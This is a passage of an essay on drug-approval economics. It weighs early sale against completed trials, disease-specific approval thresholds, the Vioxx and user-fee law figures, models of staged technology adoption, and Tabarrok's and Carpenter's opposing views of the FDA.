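For the 50% drug, selling early is the best choice if the trial survives and the worst if it collapses. Selling early is worth the risk only if the trial has less than a 30% chance of collapsing. If the trial is certain to collapse, selling early is better than waiting only when p is above 68%. Doctors might learn something by using the drug, but they learned almost nothing by using stents.

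Some harm continues after a company withdraws a product. Patients can't undo a gene therapy, and a cancer that a drug started may take years to appear. Suppose a year of selling a bad drug kills 500 people at once and another 2,500 later. H is then 3,000, the threshold rises to 75%, and the 50% drug should wait. Deaths from waiting are irreversible too, but B already counts them. Irreversibility is a reason for caution when a short period of sale causes harm that continues long after it is discovered.

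AI could change the decision by raising p. At 80%, selling early is better than waiting, even if it ends the trial. Finishing the trial still saves lives, but fewer as p rises: 4,500 at 10%, 1,000 at 80% and 250 at 95%.

The regulator has to know p, though, and a company's own estimate is not good enough. The regulator could test an AI system by having it forecast the results of several hundred trials before they end. If about 80% of the drugs it gave an 80% chance of success succeeded, the regulator could start to trust its forecasts. AI-designed drugs have no such record yet. A drug forecast to work could also still have a rare side effect, so p may rise less than the success rate does.

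### How much proof for each disease?

The same reasoning applies when a trial has finished and the regulator must decide how good the result has to be. By custom, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, looked for the limit on this chance that would do the least harm for each of 25 leading causes of death in the United States.

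The method is easiest to follow in the working paper of the same title by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015). Rejecting a good drug leaves patients with the burden of their disease, and approving an ineffective one exposes them to side effects without benefit. Montazerhodjat and Lo scored both harms from 0 for full health to 1 for death, using US figures on deaths and disability. They scored side effects at 0.07 per patient for every disease, and the burden of disease at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

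If H is 0.07 and B is 0.71, the formula for early sale gives a threshold of 9%. A regulator should therefore approve a pancreatic cancer drug once its chance of working, given the evidence, is above 9%. For prostate cancer the threshold is 58%.

They also let the size of the trial vary, because each extra patient delays a good drug for everyone else and exposes one more person to a bad one. For a trial of a given size, the best passing mark is

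passing mark = z/2 − ln(r)/z

Here z is a working drug's average score in the trial, which rises with the number of patients, and r is the harm of rejecting a good drug divided by the harm of approving a bad one. For pancreatic cancer, r is about 10 and z about 2.8, so the passing mark is about 0.6, compared with the usual 1.96. A useless drug would pass more than a quarter of the time.

| Disease | Burden per patient | Best number of patients per group | Best chance of passing for a useless drug |
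|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 28% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 17% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 15% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5% |
| Heart disease from narrowed arteries | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The published version gives 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. By these figures, the FDA is far too strict about the deadliest diseases and slightly too lenient about some milder ones. The economist Alex Tabarrok cites the result as evidence that the agency is far too conservative, especially for severe diseases.

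The figure for pancreatic cancer depends on some generous assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed before each trial that the drug had a 50% chance of working. If ten of every hundred candidates worked instead, about ten good drugs and 25 useless ones would pass with a 28% limit, so seven in ten approved drugs would do nothing. The formula would then put the best limit at about 8% for a trial of the same size.

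They also counted the whole burden of the disease as the harm from rejecting a good drug, although the trial is designed to detect a small effect, an eighth of a standard deviation. If a working drug removed a tenth of the burden, the best limit would again be about 8%. With both changes it would be about 1.4%, which is stricter than the FDA's usual limit. Deadlier diseases would still deserve looser limits after these changes, but the size of the adjustment would be different.

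If AI made the drugs entering trials more likely to work, it would instead favor a looser approval standard. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that, for pancreatic cancer, raising that likelihood from 50% to 60% would raise the best limit on the chance of approving a useless drug from 27.9% to 51.2%. A useless drug would then pass more often than not, and the trial would hardly influence the decision.

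Somebody has to choose these inputs, and Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients, doctors, companies and others should advise on how to weigh the harm from each error, while FDA keeps the final decision. FDA has also drafted guidance on Bayesian trial methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier knowledge. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the agency's description of that knowledge as pre-study information, since many people think of it as subjective belief. The paper notes that researchers already use earlier knowledge to decide how many patients to enrol.

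### Years of life under the user-fee law

The 1992 user-fee law gave Americans new drugs sooner, and it may have let some dangerous ones through. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated both effects in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008). They used sales data to estimate that faster access was worth $7–20 billion to patients and $7–11 billion to drug companies, a total they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that at most 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

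They called the 56,000 an extreme upper bound, because they reached it by attributing every withdrawal to the law and assuming that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. In another summary, Philipson and Sun put the law's gains at $18–31 billion and the safety losses at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion.

The gain includes the companies' profits as well as the benefit to patients, with every $100,000 counted as one year of life. Patients' share is 70,000–200,000 years.

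The estimate of harm has a more serious fault. Philipson and colleagues put Vioxx deaths at about 1,350 using reports that doctors, patients and companies chose to send to FDA, but most side effects go unreported. If 44% of the 88,000 to 140,000 extra heart cases in David Graham's estimate were fatal, as his team assumed, and each death meant about 16 lost years of life, Vioxx alone caused the loss of roughly 630,000 to 1,000,000 years of life, which is more than the law's whole estimated benefit.

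FDA officials disputed Graham's estimate, and the agency might well have approved Vioxx without the law. If the law only brought the drug to market 14 months earlier, the average fall in review time, and use was steady over the 64 months it was on sale, then about 140,000 to 220,000 of the lost years of life would be due to the law. That is close to the estimated gain from all the other drugs, so it isn't clear whether the law saved more years of life than were lost because of it. The answer depends on one very widely used painkiller, for a condition that already had other treatments.

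### Models of how fast to adopt a risky technology

Economists have also asked how quickly a whole society should adopt a technology that could turn out to be disastrous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may have a hidden danger. If the danger appears, some industries will be unable to switch back.

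In their example, the new technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, half of the industries using the technology cannot stop using it, and the damage is one to five times what each industry produces. With each year that passes without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls, reaching about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

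The best plan is to let the least dangerous industries adopt the new technology first and the rest follow as worry about harm fades. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

In the model, faster improvement in a technology justifies slower adoption. The damage from a disaster grows in proportion to the technology's power. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a few years' delay matters little compared with permanent damage. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses, and faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

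Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people will learn of the danger over time, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning about harms that appear only in use. In the second case, the need to learn is a reason to adopt the technology sooner, provided people can stop using it.

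Suppose that selling the made-up drug for a year were the only way to find out whether it was good, and that doctors would use it for one more year if it was. The company would risk (1 − p)H once to gain pB in each of two years, so the threshold would fall from one third to 500/2,500, or 20%. But if a trial can show whether the drug is good without any sales, the threshold stays at one third. Gans lists drugs among the products that can be tested before release.

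Gans finds that if people can't stop using a technology, regulators who expect it to be safe should slow down to learn first. Those who expect it to be harmful may want to allow a little use at first, as long as good news could change their minds.

Regulators learn about a drug both as more people use it and as time passes. A trial can show whether a drug lowers blood pressure, but only mass vaccination revealed the rare heart inflammation in teenage boys. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model, where some side effects appear only with enough use and enough time. In the model, the company running the technology gains more than society does if things go well, or suffers less if they go badly, and nobody can reverse an expansion.

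Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when a regulator doesn't know what a company knows or wants, it gets the best guaranteed outcome by capping use and raising the cap as evidence comes in. This is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later. They leave open where the cap should be and who should set it.

Drug trials already work much like this, since each phase enrolls more people than the one before. After approval there is no cap, and millions may take the drug within a year or two.

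The argument for slowing adoption everywhere at once is much weaker for drugs, because one drug's harms are seldom shared by others and doctors can usually stop prescribing it. When Vioxx was withdrawn, doctors switched patients to other painkillers, and nobody had to give up new medicines in general. This resembles Acemoglu and Lensman's case of small damage, in which faster progress is a reason to adopt a technology faster, though still in stages.

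However, some treatments can harm people who never took them. Overusing an antibiotic breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people, and an engineered virus might spread beyond the patient. AI could also cause drugs that used to fail separately to fail together. If dozens of companies relied on the same model to predict liver damage, and it missed one type, their drugs might all share the same hidden fault. A separate trial of each drug could reveal the fault, unless the companies had replaced those trials with the model's predictions.

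### The deaths nobody sees

Tabarrok's main argument is about incentives. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, a page on a website he runs with the economist Daniel Klein, compares the victims of approving a harmful drug with the victims of delaying a good one. Journalists can find and interview the first group, but hardly anyone notices the second, including their families, who don't know that a treatment was possible. Tabarrok calls this an "invisible graveyard" in a passage that appears in Center for Freedom and Prosperity's *Deadly, Expensive, and Foolish Policies from the Food and Drug Administration*.

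An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for more evidence than patients would choose. The FDA's history gives this some support, since reviews became very slow in the 1960s and stayed slow for decades. But officials aren't always pushed toward asking for more evidence, as the approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm and Daniel Carpenter's work on review deadlines both show.

Tabarrok's second argument is based on off-label prescribing. Once FDA has approved a drug for one disease, American doctors may prescribe it for any other, and nobody has to prove to FDA that it works for the new use. Doctors rely instead on journals, colleagues and their own experience. Tabarrok points out in *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing* that most hospital patients receive drugs prescribed this way. He asks why a company must prove effectiveness for the first use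 if medicine works tolerably well without that proof for later uses.

Critics reply that off-label prescribing doesn't work so well. *FDA Involvement in Off-Label Use* (2017) reports that over 70% of off-label prescriptions have little or no scientific support. A drug can work without that support, but some off-label uses failed when tested in a large trial, such as giving the clotting drug factor VIIa for bleeding in the brain. Every off-label drug has also been through human trials and a safety review for its original use. The off-label record is therefore some evidence about dropping proof of effectiveness for additional uses, but very little about selling untested drugs.

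Tabarrok doesn't oppose testing. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, another page of the same website, argues that a voluntary, competitive system would better balance the costs and benefits of tests. The FDA could publish its verdict on each drug without banning those it rates poorly, as the magazine *Consumer Reports* does for washing machines. A single yes or no can't suit all patients. A woman with no other treatment left may sensibly accept a drug with a 15% chance of working, while a man who is doing well on an older drug would be foolish to switch to it.

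### Why a drug market needs trust

Carpenter thinks approval helps make a drug market possible. Patients can't tell a good pill from a useless one before taking it, and often can't afterward either. Suppose half of new drugs work, and a course of a working drug is worth $1,000 to a patient. Someone who can't tell the drugs apart will pay at most $500. If the maker of a working drug needs $700 a course to recover its research costs, it will give up, and the drugs left on sale will be worse on average. Patients will then offer even less. If approval separates the good drugs from the bad, patients will pay up to $1,000, and the company can afford the research.

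The stent study supports this, since testing made doctors in Grennan and Town's model much more willing to use stents. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) similarly argues that clear rules attract investment in AI because uncertainty puts investors off. Much of the research behind that claim concerns environmental rules, so Stern's finding that clear FDA guidelines sped up device approvals is more relevant here.

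Tabarrok can answer that a published rating would create as much trust as a ban. In the example, patients only need to know which drugs work. Insurers and hospitals would refuse to pay for drugs without a good rating, as Medicare refused to pay for Aduhelm outside clinical trials.

Carpenter replies that companies pay for the evidence because FDA can refuse to let them sell a drug without it. A phase 3 trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that suspects its drug is weak would prefer never to run one. Medicare could reject Aduhelm because Biogen had run two large trials, and Biogen ran them because it needed approval. Companies seldom run trials that regulators don't demand. Makers of AI devices seldom did, although good evidence might have helped them win over hospitals.

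Carpenter's side has the better evidence on this point. Some companies would still test their drugs under a rating system, particularly those confident of a good result. But in the 13-year example, for a drug with a 50% chance of being good, 2,500 lives are lost if the trial doesn't happen, while 750 are lost during a three-year wait. Tabarrok's case is strongest when a trial would continue anyway or when a drug's chance of working is already high.

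### Proposals in between

Most practical proposals try to give patients a drug sooner while still requiring the trial. Accelerated approval already works this way. Montazerhodjat and Lo mention staggered approval and adaptive licensing, under which a regulator first allows sale to a limited group and widens that group as results arrive. The European Medicines Agency was piloting adaptive licensing when they wrote.

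The timing of the trial matters most in such schemes. Early sale can do less damage to the trial if the company enrolls its patients before sales begin. For cancer drugs with accelerated approval, confirmation took half as long when the trial was already under way. Enrolling early is harder for rare diseases, because a trial may need nearly every patient with the disease and early sale would compete for the same people.

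A licence could also expire automatically unless the company delivers its results, but regulators may not enforce the deadline. If the trial is unfinished and patients depend on the product, officials have good reasons to extend the licence, as EU lawmakers repeatedly did for older medical devices. A cap on patient numbers that rises as evidence accumulates is easier to enforce, because nobody has to withdraw a product.

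About 20 million Americans took Vioxx. If the FDA had capped it at one million users until a three-year placebo trial finished, the cap would have prevented about 95% of the extra heart cases, assuming the same rate of harm. The other 19 million people would have had to use older painkillers, which is a modest sacrifice. But the same cap on the only drug for a deadly cancer would be cruel. If more patients wanted a drug than the cap allowed, a lottery would be a fair way to choose among them, and researchers could compare the winners with the losers as another randomised trial.

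Early human trials need a different calculation because they expose so few people. If a candidate has a 10% chance of eventually saving 1,000 lives a year, making it available six months sooner would save 50 lives on average. That benefit must be weighed against the risk to a few dozen volunteers, whom an ethics committee still protects. This comparison favours Australia's notification system, though the benefit shrinks if a later queue for phase 3 cancels out the time saved.

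Regulators could also match the evidence they demand to the risk, as they already do by sorting devices into classes. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a similar "regulatory sandbox" for AI, in which low-risk industries may adopt the technology freely while high-risk ones wait. For drugs, this approach would mean looser limits for deadly diseases without treatments, and longer safety trials for pills that millions of fairly healthy people will take. Judging by the Vioxx figures, the longer trials seem at least as important as the looser limits.

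Off-label prescribing would undermine such a scheme. A company could win approval for a pancreatic cancer drug on weak evidence, and doctors could then prescribe it for much milder illnesses, for which that evidence would not have been enough. A regulator that loosens its standard for one disease would therefore need to limit other uses until better results arrive, for example by letting only cancer centres dispense the drug. That would take away some of the off-label freedom that Tabarrok values, but it would let dying patients have the drug years earlier than they can now.
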